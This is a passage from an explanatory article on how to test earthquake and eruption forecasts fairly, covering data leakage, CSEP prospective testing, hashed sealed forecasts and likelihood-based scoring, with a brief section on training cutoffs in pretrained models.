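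The networks did worst after large earthquakes, probably because none of the five takes the magnitudes of past earthquakes into account, as ETAS does. They also use only a limited stretch of history. In quiet periods they could do better than ETAS, which assumes a constant background rate. The result is therefore good evidence against these five models but much weaker evidence against neural networks in general.

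EarthquakeNPP also has some leakage. Two of its data sets come from a catalog that Ross and colleagues published in 2019, after searching old recordings for signals that resembled those of known earthquakes. Their test period begins in 2016, when no forecaster had that catalog. If the known earthquakes included the aftershocks of a large event, the search would also have been especially likely to find small earthquakes on the same fault before that event. ETAS and the networks receive the same data, so the leakage probably affects their ranking less than it inflates their performance above what either could have achieved at the time.

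### What the neural models of 2026 claim

Two models published in 2026 reportedly do better on these data. Zhu also trained a version of QuakeGen to forecast daily seismicity in southern California, and reports that it matches ETAS in two regions of EarthquakeNPP, the Salton Sea and the San Jacinto fault zone. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, claim that their model, Fusion, beats ETAS on timing. Fusion gives a network the output of a fitted ETAS model along with the 20 most recent earthquakes, and it also learns from earthquakes smaller than those it forecasts. With those small events included, Fusion timed earthquakes of magnitude 3 and above better than ETAS did in the Italian sequence of 2016 and 2017, and it had the best timing score across the five EarthquakeNPP catalogs.

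Fusion's magnitude forecasts were no better overall than those from the Gutenberg–Richter law. Fusion also doesn't use locations, so it could not help the agency decide where to send inspectors. Still, the gain in timing is plausible, because Fusion starts from ETAS and only has to learn what ETAS misses.

Neither paper's evidence comes from a prospective test. The Italian earthquakes happened nine years before Xiong and colleagues published, and the data in EarthquakeNPP end in 2021. The benchmark's chronological splits prevent one kind of leakage, but anyone who designs a model for it can look at the test years and at how earlier models failed on them. Xiong and colleagues mention that they used logarithms of the magnitudes because the network did worse with raw values. Such a comparison is harmless if it uses only training data, but it leaks a little information if it uses the test events.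 Dozens of small choices like this go into any network. As more teams publish scores on the same test years, the best score will increasingly reflect the search through past data described earlier.

### A GPS signal two hours before large earthquakes

Leakage can also occur without a model, for example when researchers look for warning signs of earthquakes that have already happened. A recent case shows how hard it can be to rule out.

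In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet reported in *Science* that faults seem to start slipping slowly about two hours before a large earthquake. They used 3,026 GPS records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. The slip would be far too small to see at one station, so they added the records together:

$$S(t)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\mathbf{u}_{ij}(t)\cdot\mathbf{g}_{ij}}{\sigma_{ij}^2}$$

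Here $\mathbf{u}_{ij}(t)$ is the movement of station $j$ at time $t$ before earthquake $i$, $\mathbf{g}_{ij}$ is the movement that slip at the earthquake's starting point would cause at that station, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the station's noise level. The sum $S$ grows when stations move as they would if the fault were already slipping. It fluctuated around zero for 46 hours and then rose. A similar rise appeared in only 0.03% of 100,000 sets of records from random times.

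Bletery and Nocquet had to know where each earthquake started and which way the fault slipped to calculate $\mathbf{g}_{ij}$. The geophysicist Roland Bürgmann told Owen (2023, *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*) that they could not have done the study without knowing when, where and how big the earthquakes were. Using this information is legitimate in a search for a physical process, but it means the result was not a forecast.

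Bletery and Nocquet had published their data and code, so Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard were soon able to reanalyze the data. GPS stations in the same region share errors, for example from slightly inaccurate estimates of satellite orbits. When Bradley and Hubbard removed these shared errors, the signal disappeared.

Bletery and Nocquet (2024) confirmed this in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?* For the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations, they averaged the records from stations more than 200 kilometers away and subtracted that average from every record. The rise disappeared, and the averages alone produced a similar one. But they argue that the subtraction may remove real slip along with the noise. When they added an artificial slip signal to GPS records from a day earlier, the subtraction erased it. However, the outcome depended on which stretch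 of noise they used, and the subtraction generally made the artificial signal easier to see, which considerably weakens their argument.

Bletery and Nocquet's other arguments are better. The rise was largest when they assumed the correct starting points rather than any of 80 others on a grid around them, and it faded when they assumed the wrong direction of slip. There is no obvious reason why shared noise would favor the correct starting points. Yet when they randomly swapped the expected movements among the stations for each earthquake, 6.5% of the swaps gave a rise at least as strong, which is much weaker evidence than the 0.03% figure. That smaller figure also depended partly on how steadily the curve climbed at the end, a measure they now consider unreliable. Three earthquakes carried 39% of the weight in the sum, and the signal was much weaker without them. Bletery and Nocquet have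 withdrawn a separate claim about an oscillation before the Tohoku earthquake, which they now attribute to noise.

An earthquake can also leak into earlier data more directly, through the software that calculated the GPS positions. The software processes the measurements forward and then backward in time, so positions from before an earthquake depend slightly on measurements from after it. Bletery and Nocquet calculate that the effect should be negligible and found no sign of it in the combined data, but they recommend checking by deliberately moving an antenna. Calculating positions in real time would avoid the effect.

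Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, show how convincing a false signal can be. They applied the method to 24 stations near the magnitude 7.8 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey in February 2023 and found what looked like accelerating slip in the last few hours, equivalent to a magnitude 7.0 earthquake. The signal was stronger than any before 192 random times treated as "fake earthquakes", was largest at the true starting point, and remained after they removed shared noise. But they had processed the GPS data one day at a time, and the recorded positions of the two most heavily weighted stations jumped at midnight, shortly before the earthquake struck at 01:17 Universal Time. When they processed the days together, the signal vanished. The fake earthquakes were a weak check for this error because only about one random time in twelve falls within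 two hours after midnight.

This shows that a signal can pass the same kinds of checks that Bletery and Nocquet rely on and still come from data processing. It doesn't refute their 2023 result, since most large earthquakes don't happen just after midnight. But shared noise seems the likelier explanation of their signal too, though nobody has established that.

New earthquakes could settle the matter. Bletery and Nocquet have added 19, bringing the total to 109, and the final rise grew from 1.82 to 2.1 times the highest earlier peak, which is some evidence in their favor. However, the total still includes the 90 earthquakes in which they first saw the signal. Of the four additions with substantial weight, two date from 2021 and one from February 2023, so only the fourth, the 2024 Noto earthquake, came after the *Science* paper. They also dropped a station near Noto because its contribution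 depended on which agency's earthquake location they used, although keeping it would have lowered the figure only to 2.06. A cleaner test would fix the two-hour window, the choice of stations and the treatment of noise in advance, then count only later earthquakes.

### Warning patterns before three earthquakes out of five

Machine learning can search for warning signs among many more features than a person could follow. In 2026 Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues published *Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization of earthquake catalog*, a study from the GFZ Helmholtz Centre for Geosciences in Potsdam, Germany. They grouped small earthquakes into "families" that were close in time, space and magnitude, and described each family by about 100 numbers, such as how tightly its events clustered. An algorithm then sorted the families into categories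 without using the time of the large earthquake.

A distinctive category appeared mainly in the eight months before the Kahramanmaraş earthquake, another in about the three months before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, and others in the two weeks before the magnitude 8.1 Iquique earthquake in Chile in 2014. No such category preceded the Amatrice earthquake in Italy in 2016. At Noto, the most alarming category consisted of aftershocks of a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in 2023, and only a less alarming one persisted until the magnitude 7.5 earthquake on 1 January 2024.

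The algorithm was not given the outcomes, but the researchers knew them. They chose the three successful cases because earlier studies had found unusual activity before those events. The Kahramanmaraş catalog covered a circle of 50 kilometers around the future epicenter, which nobody could have drawn in 2022. They tried five sorting algorithms on that catalog, found that only two gave categories that fitted the known history of the region, and used the simpler one, K-means, for all five cases. None of this is improper in exploratory work, and the team found similar categories with a much smaller set of features, which makes a fluke of one feature less likely. But the agreement with the known history is partly a result of these choices.

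The team also replayed the catalogs in chronological order. For Kahramanmaraş, they fitted three categories to the data from 2017 to 2019, added later families one at a time, and measured how much a fourth category would improve the fit. The improvement grew from the middle of 2022, some months before the earthquake. Similar changes appeared about a month before L'Aquila and two weeks before Iquique, but not before Amatrice or Noto. *Hidden seismicity patterns before large earthquakes uncovered*, from GFZ, describes this as testing the method "prospectively". By CSEP's definition it is at best pseudo-prospective, because the researchers already knew the outcomes when they chose the features, the algorithm and the regions.

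All five records end in a large earthquake, so the replay can't show how often the same change occurs without a large earthquake following. An agency would need that number first. The method also relies on an expert to judge how dangerous a new category is, and that judgment would have to become a written rule before a test. Finally, Karimpouli and colleagues expect the method to work only when an earthquake has a preparatory phase that shows up in the catalog. This is physically reasonable, and GFZ says that some faults may fail without warning. But if the only sign of a preparatory phase is that the method found one, no miss can count against the method. A prospective test would have to count every large earthquake in the region, including those like Amatrice.

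### Pretrained models and the training cutoff

Language models and other pretrained systems learn from a vast amount of material before anyone gives them a forecasting task. Suppose the agency gives such a model the Japanese catalog up to 31 December 2023 and asks where earthquakes will strike the next day. If the model's training data included reports of the Noto earthquake of 1 January 2024, the test is worthless. Even if the model doesn't recall the earthquake, training on material about the fault that broke would be enough to bias the forecast. Telling the model to answer as if it were still 2023 doesn't remove what it has learned.

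Developers therefore state a training cutoff, the date when a model's training data supposedly end. A test on events after that date is much better than one on earlier events, but it relies on the developer's account of data that outsiders usually can't inspect. A web page from 2022 may include a paragraph that somebody added in 2024, and later rounds of training may add newer facts. Testers can ask the model about events after the cutoff. A correct, specific answer would reveal a leak, but a wrong answer would not rule one out.

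A clean test also goes out of date as newer models come out. Suppose a tester asks a model to invent a forecasting method as good as one published after the model's cutoff. That model has to work out the method itself, but a newer model may have been trained on the paper describing it, so a higher score would not show that the newer model was any better at inventing methods.

Past earthquakes have the same problem. Each new model will have a later training cutoff, so its training data may include earthquakes that were safe to use for testing its predecessor. Future earthquakes cannot be in any model's training data, so the agency needs no assurance about what that data contains and can even test a model whose developer kept no record of it. The agency does need proof that the forecast existed before the earthquake, which is one reason for an independent testing center to hold the code.

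## Registering, freezing and running the forecasts

The testing center for California held other people's models and ran them itself for eleven years. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27 models issued 51,625 next-day earthquake forecasts between August 2007 and August 2018. The agency and Zhu could copy most of this procedure for QuakeGen and learn as much from its failures as from its successes.

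### A CSEP experiment from start to finish

The participants begin by agreeing on a grid, a catalog and a set of tests. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, describe the Californian grid. It has squares 0.1 degrees on a side, a depth limit of 30 kilometers and steps of 0.1 magnitude from 3.95 to 8.95, with one open bin above that. Each forecast is a table of the expected number of earthquakes in every combination of square and magnitude:

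$$7{,}682 \text{ squares} \times 51 \text{ magnitude bins} = 391{,}782 \text{ numbers}$$

Schorlemmer and colleagues explain that before CSEP, researchers tended to test their models on whichever regions, periods, magnitude scales and data sets they preferred. With a common grid, modelers can't choose only the regions where their model happens to do well.

Next, the modelers submit their entries. For an earlier Californian test, they submitted finished five-year forecasts before 1 January 2006. Daily forecasts depend on the previous day's earthquakes, so for these they submit source code instead. The center had three identical computers. Staff installed and debugged each model on the first, then ran it on the second for weeks or months to check that it reproduced the modelers' outputs from the same inputs. After passing this check, the model moved to the third computer, which issued the official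 forecasts. These checks show whether the code works without its author, and handing it over prevents the author from adjusting forecasts by hand.

At midnight Universal Time each day, the models received the same catalog of earlier earthquakes and produced their tables for the next 24 hours. A modeler could not use better data than a rival, revise a forecast later or skip an inconvenient day. But with a fixed hour, if a large earthquake strikes at 1 a.m., the next 23 hours of aftershocks count against a forecast made before it. Longer forecast periods make this problem worse. In Japan, one-year forecasts became meaningless after the 2011 Tohoku earthquake because its aftershocks dominated the year. QuakeGen forecasts 1.6 hours after a mainshock, so its test would need a rule that starts a forecast after each qualifying earthquake and requires every rival model to forecast at the same moment.

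Finally, the center compares the tables with the agreed catalog. Nobody may argue afterward, as people did with earlier predictions, that an earthquake just outside a square should count. This rule also prevents CSEP from testing forecasts of which fault will break, because no independent authority consistently reports that and scoring them would require somebody's interpretation.

None of these steps requires the center to understand a model, so the procedure works for a neural network as well as for ETAS. QuakeGen starts from random noise, so Zhu would also have to fix the random numbers for the center to reproduce a forecast exactly.

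### Preregistration, blinding and independence

CSEP's procedure combines preregistration, blinding and independent testing, which are easy to confuse. Preregistration means recording the forecast and the rules for judging it before the outcome. This prevents people from changing the claim to fit what happened, and if the register is complete, it also exposes failures that might otherwise go unreported. Blinding means withholding information from people whose judgment it might sway. An independent tester has no stake in the result, and so no motive to rerun or discard a forecast that does badly.

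A test can have an independent scorer or rules fixed in advance without having both. Kagan had no stake in the VAN earthquake predictions, but the VAN group had not fixed the rules beforehand, so the verdict depended on how Kagan treated aftershocks. M8's developers published their rules first but scored the test themselves.

In a prospective test, the modeler cannot know the outcome in advance, but the people who record it may have seen the forecast. This hardly matters when a seismic network calculates magnitudes by a routine that does not use forecasts. It would matter for a model that forecasts illness, if the diagnosing doctor has seen the forecast. Such a test should hide the forecast from the doctor, even if an independent center runs it.

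Preregistration has to cover the tests as well as the forecasts. In California, only two of 21 models passed a test of earthquake numbers that assumes little variation, while 20 passed a test that allows for more variation. Bayona and colleagues give good reasons for preferring the more tolerant test, and they report both results. A tester who chose one test after seeing the data and reported only that result could have made the same models look like failures or successes.

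Complete independence is hard to find in a small field. Maximilian Werner, an author of both papers on the Californian experiment, also helped to design several of the models in it, including some of the better ones. The main protections against favoritism are that the code ran automatically and that the forecasts are now public, so anyone can recalculate the scores.

### Missing days, old software and revised catalogs

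Most of the models have gaps in their records. Serafini and colleagues list as many as 23 missing days for one model, mainly because of technical problems. Even a few missing days in several years can matter, depending on which days they are. In the first two days after the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor-Cucapah earthquake of 2010, every model then running forecast too few earthquakes. A model that had crashed on those days would have avoided the penalty and looked better than the others.

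When a model misses a forecast, the agency should fill the gap with the reference forecast, so that the model scores the same as the reference on that day. If the agency instead compared models only on days for which all of them have forecasts, one unreliable model would remove data from every model's test. The agency should also report the number of gaps, since it cannot use a forecast that fails to arrive after a large earthquake.

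The archive also contained two different forecasts for the same day in five cases, spread over four models. Serafini and colleagues compared both versions with the forecasts for neighboring days and, where neither looked clearly right, kept the newer one. Five cases in more than 50,000 can hardly have changed the results. But they made these choices years after the earthquakes, and a rule that the first complete file counts would have made them unnecessary.

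When a run failed, staff sometimes reprocessed the files by hand. The test remains prospective only if the rerun uses the old code and the catalog as it stood on the forecast date. The center stored the models' inputs, which makes a fair rerun possible.

Catalog revisions also affect the outcomes. With a limit of 3.95, an earthquake of magnitude 4.0 counts and one of 3.9 does not. If the catalog's operators adopted a method that raised every magnitude by 0.1, the Gutenberg–Richter law with a $b$ of 1 implies that the number of qualifying earthquakes would rise by a factor of $10^{0.1}\approx1.26$. All the models would then seem to forecast too few earthquakes, although their ranking might barely change. Fixing the date on which testers read the catalog would not solve this. Schorlemmer and colleagues acknowledge that CSEP still needs a way to estimate how far catalogs differ from what happened.

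Software can also become unusable during a long test. The center ran the STEP model, which uses the Reasenberg–Jones model for aftershocks and was written in the commercial language MATLAB. Licensing problems ended that version's run in January 2013. A Java version had started in September 2010, so the two overlapped for 29 months, long enough to compare them. But the Java version covered a smaller region, so it did not simply continue the old record.

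Serafini and colleagues describe a newer tool, floatCSEP, that packages an experiment's rules, data and models so others can rerun it. A package can also include the surrounding software, which should keep the experiment runnable for longer. The package does not show when the modeler finished the model, so somebody still has to deposit a dated copy before the test begins.

Freezing a model preserves any errors in it. One model that Kagan and Jackson contributed forecast about 0.0016 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more per square kilometer per day, about 4,600 times the 0.00000035 implied by its published description. The discrepancy suggests a programming error, and Bayona and colleagues recommend a review of the code. The acceptance checks compared the center's output with the modelers' own, so they could not catch an error present in both. Comparing the expected total with past earthquakes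 probably would have caught it. Once a test has started, a corrected model should enter as a new version, and the faulty one should keep its bad score.

### Models that improve during the test

A developer may produce a better model long before a five-year test ends. If the agency lets the developer switch models partway through, the final score will combine results from both and won't measure the performance of either one. Forbidding changes avoids this problem, but the model may be obsolete by the time the agency has a thorough assessment of it.

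The simplest remedy is to give each version its own name, starting date and record. A developer then cannot claim an earlier version's successes for a new one. But versions that start at different times are tested on different earthquakes. To compare models fairly, Bayona and colleagues had to divide the Californian experiment into six periods, the shortest of which contained only 27 earthquakes.

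Running the old and new versions side by side is better where the center has the resources. Two versions of ETAS in the experiment differed only in how widely they spread the expected earthquakes around past ones. Both forecast the same earthquakes from January 2013 to July 2016, and the version that spread them less did significantly better. Since that was the only difference, the test showed that the narrower spread had helped. A parallel test of two versions of QuakeGen could likewise show whether a change helped, even if no one understood the network, provided that Zhu changed one thing at a time.

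Later models can also make forecasts for the archived days. Serafini and Bayona (2026) compared a newer Californian model, UCERF3-ETAS, with the 27 models and found that it did better in most periods. The comparison is useful but uneven, because UCERF3-ETAS came out in 2017, when most of the test earthquakes were already known. Serafini and colleagues warn those using the archive this way to train only on earthquakes from before 2008.

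The remaining remedy is to freeze the training method and let the model change. The Californian models kept the same parameters throughout, and one version of ETAS was still running in 2018 with parameters fitted to earthquakes from 1898 to 1984. Bayona and colleagues suggest more regular updates to the parameters that control how many aftershocks an earthquake produces. If a program refits the model on the first of each month, using all data up to the day before, nobody makes any choices and the test remains prospective. The test then assesses the whole procedure of refitting and forecasting. For a neural network, the rule would also have to specify when training stops, which of several training runs to use and what to do if a run fails.

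These remedies work best together. The agency could keep the January 2027 version of QuakeGen running unchanged, enter an automatically retrained copy alongside it, and enter any redesigned network as a new version. If the retrained copy began to forecast less accurately than the frozen one, the agency would know that the new data or the retraining rule was making the forecasts worse.

### AoyuX: a rehearsal in China

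A team can try out such a retraining rule on past data before spending years on a prospective test. Li, Zhang and Sornette (2025), in *Design and Implementation of a ~25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China*, did this with AoyuX, a testing platform for the Sichuan-Yunnan region of southwestern China. For each of the 288 months from January 2000 to December 2023 in turn, they refitted two versions of ETAS to the earthquakes recorded from 1985 up to the day before that month began. They then simulated the month 100,000 times with each version, producing nearly 58 million simulated catalogs in total.

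The two versions differed only in the background rate $\mu$, which one kept the same everywhere and the other let vary from place to place. Li and colleagues divided the region into triangles of five sizes, the smallest covering 195 square kilometers, and also treated the whole region of 780,000 square kilometers as a single unit. For each size and each of five magnitude thresholds from 3.0 to 5.0, they compared the probabilities the two versions had assigned to the observed number of earthquakes.

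The varying background did better for thresholds of 3.0 and 3.5, and for the region as a whole. The gains were concentrated where earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more had occurred. In most of the other combinations, any difference could not be distinguished from chance. With triangles of 12,470 square kilometers, the scatter in the difference between the two scores was 2.6 times its average at a threshold of 3.0, but 94 times at 4.5. The rehearsal would have shown a team planning a prospective test at 4.5 that the test was likely to be inconclusive.

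The rehearsal also exposed a gap in the rules. In May 2008 the magnitude 8.0 Wenchuan earthquake and its aftershocks produced more earthquakes than any of the 100,000 simulations for that month. What probability had the model given to a number that it never simulated? Li and colleagues tried leaving such cases out, assigning them a fixed probability of one in ten billion, and extending the curve of the simulated numbers. The choice affected the scores considerably. They recommend extending the curve, because theory and data both suggest that large numbers of aftershocks follow a power law, but this still requires deciding how much of the curve to fit. For May 2008 and a threshold of 3.0, the results were:

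| Share of simulations used to extend the curve | Uniform background, $\log_{10}$ of probability | Varying background, $\log_{10}$ of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | −15.5 | −23.4 |
| Top 30% | −19.4 | −17.3 |
| Top 50% | −12.3 | −12.1 |

The uniform version outperforms the varying version by a factor of about 100 million with the top 10%, but the varying version is ahead by a factor of about 100 with the top 30%. Li and colleagues chose 30% because it was the smallest share that worked in every case. They say the choice does not determine their main conclusions, which rest on many other months. But in a prospective test, a single earthquake like Wenchuan could decide the result, so the participants would need to choose the share before the earthquake happened.

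AoyuX was still a test on past data, so hindsight could influence its design. For instance, Li and colleagues smoothed the background with a power law because studies from 2007 and 2021 had found it superior, which no forecaster in 2000 could have known. Since June 2024, the platform has issued forecasts for future months, quarters and years, which can be tested without that hindsight.

### Code, forecasts or a hash

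Zhu might be willing to give QuakeGen's code to a testing center, but a company with a proprietary model might not. The company could instead submit only its forecasts, or publish a cryptographic hash of each forecast and reveal the forecast later.

| What the developer provides | What a good result supports | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code and trained network | This fixed model forecasts well without its developer | The center may lack the hardware, and the software ages |
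| Forecasts before each deadline | The developer's service forecasts well | The developer may change the model or edit its output |
| A hash now, the forecast later | The forecasts in the revealed files were good | The developer may hide other files or never reveal these |

Depositing code gives the strongest evidence, and the center can keep the code confidential. Schorlemmer and colleagues note that a model held at the center cannot change during the test. CSEP also wants to evaluate outside forecasts, such as those from government agencies, but these seldom fit its grid. The center would have to convert its own models' forecasts to the outsider's format or design a special test. It would also need automatic delivery of the forecasts and a record of every change to the model, but undocumented changes could still bias the result.

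For some purposes, submitting forecasts is enough. If the agency plans to buy a daily forecast from a company, it may not care whether a neural network or a team of seismologists produces it. But the forecast's track record applies only as long as the company keeps producing it the same way, which the agency cannot check.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method gives 64 characters for a file of any length. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash. The forecaster publishes the hash in a dated public archive and keeps the file private. When the file comes out, anyone can recalculate its hash, and a match shows that the file already existed on that date and has not changed since. (A very short forecast needs some random text added to it. Otherwise, a curious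 reader could calculate the hash of "an eruption in March 2027" and of every other month until one matched.)

A matching hash does not show that the forecaster made only one forecast. Someone could write twelve files, each naming a different month of 2027, publish the hashes in different places and reveal only the file that turned out to be right. To guard against this, the forecaster can number every file in a single public register and promise to release them all by a certain date. Readers can then count any missing file as a failure.

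### Sealed forecasts of an undersea eruption

Axial Seamount is a volcano on the seafloor about 500 kilometers off Oregon. It erupted in 1998, 2011 and 2015, and between eruptions the seafloor slowly rises as magma collects below. William Chadwick of Oregon State University and a colleague used this pattern to forecast the 2015 eruption about seven months ahead, within a one-year window. According to Chadwick (2026), the method has not worked since then because the seafloor rises at a varying rate. In 2024 Chadwick publicly forecast an eruption by the end of 2025. Science News' *An underwater volcano off Oregon didn't erupt in 2025 after all* reported that none came, and Chadwick moved the forecast to 2026.

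Chadwick also belongs to a team that keeps its forecasts secret. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (Lei, Sornette and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team seals each forecast with a hash and plans to publish the documents after the next eruption. The team began in November 2025 and made its twelfth release a year later. The design comes from an earlier experiment on financial bubbles. The secrecy is meant to prevent premature speculation, which is a reasonable concern because Chadwick's slides call one piece of press coverage of the volcano "a complete fabrication". Secrecy would be much harder to defend for a volcano beside a city, where people might need the warning.

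Their model treats an eruption as the end of an accelerating process. It fits a curve to the height of the seafloor, or to a running total based on the energy of the earthquakes:

$$\Omega(t)=A+\{B+C\cos[\omega\ln(t_c-t)-\phi]\}\,(t_c-t)^m$$

$\Omega$ is the measured quantity, $t$ is the time and $t_c$ is the critical time, when the eruption should come. If $m$ is between 0 and 1, the rate of change grows without limit as $t$ approaches $t_c$. The cosine adds oscillations that become faster as $t$ nears $t_c$, and $A$, $B$, $C$, $\omega$ and $\phi$ adjust the curve's size and shape. The team estimates $t_c$ in three ways and reports a median date with a range that should contain the eruption half the time. If the fitted $m$ exceeds 1, they conclude that the model cannot give a date.

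The register is well designed. Lei and colleagues number the documents, republish the full list of hashes with each release and promise to reveal failures along with successes. That promise matters because a lucky guess can look like skill if the failures stay hidden. At a public event in April 2025, 84 visitors guessed when Axial would erupt. Their dates ran from that day to 27 November 2026, according to Oregon State University's *Has Axial Seamount erupted yet?*, so an eruption at almost any time in between would have made at least one guess look accurate.

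The rules for running the test are looser than those for the register. The team prepares a document "when a confident forecast is identified", so months in which the model found nothing may go unrecorded. The team may also adjust the method between releases, in which case the twelve releases do not all test the same model. And if the team did not define what counts as a successful forecast, even a poor method could look good. For example, if it forecast an eruption within six months in every monthly document, the last six documents before the eruption would be right whatever the method.

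Lei and colleagues plan to develop the criteria for success after they disclose the forecasts, when they will know both the forecasts and the eruption date. They could instead publish a scoring rule now without revealing anything about the sealed dates. The rule might average the scores of all the documents, use a projection of the seafloor's rise as a simple reference, and count a month without a forecast as no better than that reference.

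## Scoring probability forecasts

Before the test starts, the agency also has to choose how to score QuakeGen. It needs to know whether the forecasts are consistent with the earthquakes that occur, and whether they are better than the reference forecast. A model can succeed at one and fail at the other. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day, the forecasts are consistent with that record but don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster gives 90% before every rainy day and 20% before every dry one. These forecasts are far more useful, even though they imply 41 rainy days and so are inconsistent with the record.

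CSEP therefore uses consistency tests to compare a forecast with the observations, and scores to compare forecasts with each other.

### The number test

CSEP's number test, or N-test, compares the number of earthquakes that occur with the number forecast. If a model forecasts 12 earthquakes and 20 occur, the tester calculates the probability of at least 20 earthquakes and the probability of at most 20, assuming the model is right. The model fails if either probability is below 2.5%.

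The result depends on how widely totals vary around their average. CSEP's early experiments assumed a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a known average rate. If the average is $\lambda$, the probability of exactly $n$ events is

$$\Pr(n)=\frac{\lambda^n e^{-\lambda}}{n!}$$

The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its average, so the variance here is 12. The probability of 20 or more earthquakes is 0.021, so the model fails the test.

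But earthquakes trigger each other, which makes busy periods busier and quiet periods quieter than a Poisson distribution allows. The negative binomial distribution has an extra parameter for this, the dispersion $\alpha$:

$$\text{variance}=\mu+\alpha\mu^2$$

where $\mu$ is the average. With $\alpha=0.1$ the variance is $12+14.4=26.4$, the probability of 20 or more earthquakes rises to 0.084, and the same model passes. It would not fail until the total reached 25.

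The wider distribution fits real catalogs better. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* gives the counts of larger Italian earthquakes in 20 five-year periods from 1907 to 2006. The counts averaged 8.55 with a variance of 23.73, which corresponds to a dispersion of about 0.2. Four of the 20 counts fell outside a Poisson distribution's 95% range, compared with an expected one.

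A wider distribution also makes bad forecasts harder to detect. The tester can estimate the dispersion from earlier decades and set it in advance, but it would be better for the modeler to forecast the whole distribution. QuakeGen already does this in a way by generating 100 possible futures for each mainshock. To run the number test on such simulations, as Stockman and colleagues did with theirs, the tester counts how many contain at least as many earthquakes as occurred. With only 100 futures, the model would fail if two of them reached the observed total and pass if three did, so the agency should ask for several thousand.

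### Log-likelihood and information gain

The number test ignores where the earthquakes happened. To include location, CSEP calculates the probability that a forecast gave to the observed count in every cell of the map. Let $\lambda_i$ be the forecast number for cell $i$ and $n_i$ the observed number. If the counts are independent and follow Poisson distributions, the probability of the whole map is the product of the probabilities for the cells. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood:

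$$\ln L=\sum_i\left(n_i\ln\lambda_i-\lambda_i-\ln n_i!\right)$$

A higher value is better. The term $n_i\ln\lambda_i$ rewards high forecasts where earthquakes occur, and $-\lambda_i$ penalizes high forecasts everywhere, so a modeler can't get a good score just by raising every forecast. The last term is the same for all models.

Here is an invented forecast for three cells, alongside a reference forecast:

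| Cell | New model | Reference | Observed | Log-likelihood, new model | Log-likelihood, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4 | −1.633 | −2.405 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 | −1.000 | −1.307 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.500 | −1.000 |
| Total | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5 | −3.133 | −4.712 |

The information gain per earthquake is the difference between the log-likelihoods divided by the number of earthquakes, $N$:

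$$I=\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_i n_i\ln\frac{\lambda_i^{\text{new}}}{\lambda_i^{\text{ref}}}-\left(\Lambda^{\text{new}}-\Lambda^{\text{ref}}\right)\right]$$

where $\Lambda$ is a forecast's total. In the example,

$$I=\frac{4\ln 2+\ln\tfrac12-0.5}{5}\approx0.316$$

Since $e^{0.316}\approx1.37$, the new model gave the observed map a probability that was higher by a factor of 1.37 for each earthquake, or 4.85 for all five. (Kagan and Leon Knopoff proposed such a measure in 1977. *Testing long-term earthquake forecasts* (2008) uses logarithms to base 2, which express the gain in bits. Here it would be 0.46 bits.)

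The derivation used the Poisson distribution, which fits earthquake counts badly. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) shows that the information gain is still a fair way to compare forecasts of expected numbers. Suppose the true average for a cell is $\mu$ and a modeler forecasts $x$. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the forecast, the modeler's average score is $\mu\ln x-x$. Its slope is $\mu/x-1$, which is zero only at $x=\mu$, so forecasting the true average gives the best average score however widely the counts vary. The number test's result, however, depends directly on the spread of the counts.

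### Tests of location, magnitude and likelihood

CSEP also uses the log-likelihood to check whether a forecast is consistent with the observed earthquakes. Testers simulate thousands of catalogs from the forecast, calculate a log-likelihood for each, and compare these values with the real catalog's. The model fails if the real catalog is less probable under the forecast than about 95% of the simulated ones.

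- The spatial test, or S-test, uses only the locations. Testers first rescale the forecast to the observed total so that an error in the number doesn't count twice.
- The magnitude test, or M-test, uses only the magnitudes. It seldom separates models, since most of them use the Gutenberg–Richter law.
- The likelihood test, or L-test, uses number, location and magnitude together.

A model that forecast far too many earthquakes could easily pass the original L-test, because a model's simulated log-likelihoods tend to be lower the more earthquakes it forecasts. Testers now prefer a conditional version, in which every simulated catalog has the same number of earthquakes as the real one.

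Clusters are also a problem for the spatial test. In December 2016, three earthquakes of about magnitude 5.5 struck near Hawthorne, Nevada, on the same day and in the same map cell. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, calculated that this cell alone contributed about −20 to one model's log-likelihood. When they used a version of the test that records only whether a cell had any earthquakes, the contribution shrank to about −6. Most of the models failed the spatial test under either version.

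An uninformative forecast can pass these tests. If a model assigns every cell on the map the same probability, the spatial log-likelihood is the same wherever the earthquakes strike, unless several share a cell. Such a forecast will rarely fail, but it doesn't help the agency decide where to send inspectors.

Bayona and colleagues found a real case of this conflict between consistency and comparison when they tested 22 models on the 40 Californian earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more from 2011 to 2020. The HKJ model, which smooths the locations of past small earthquakes, failed the spatial, conditional likelihood and Poisson number tests, yet no other model had a significantly higher information gain. EBEL-C, another model based on past earthquakes, passed the conditional likelihood test, but its information gain relative to HKJ was about −2.95 per earthquake, equivalent to a probability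 19 times lower. The conditional likelihood test does not assess the forecast total number of earthquakes, which was much too high for EBEL-C. If the agency had to choose between the two, it should have chosen HKJ and corrected its faults where it could.

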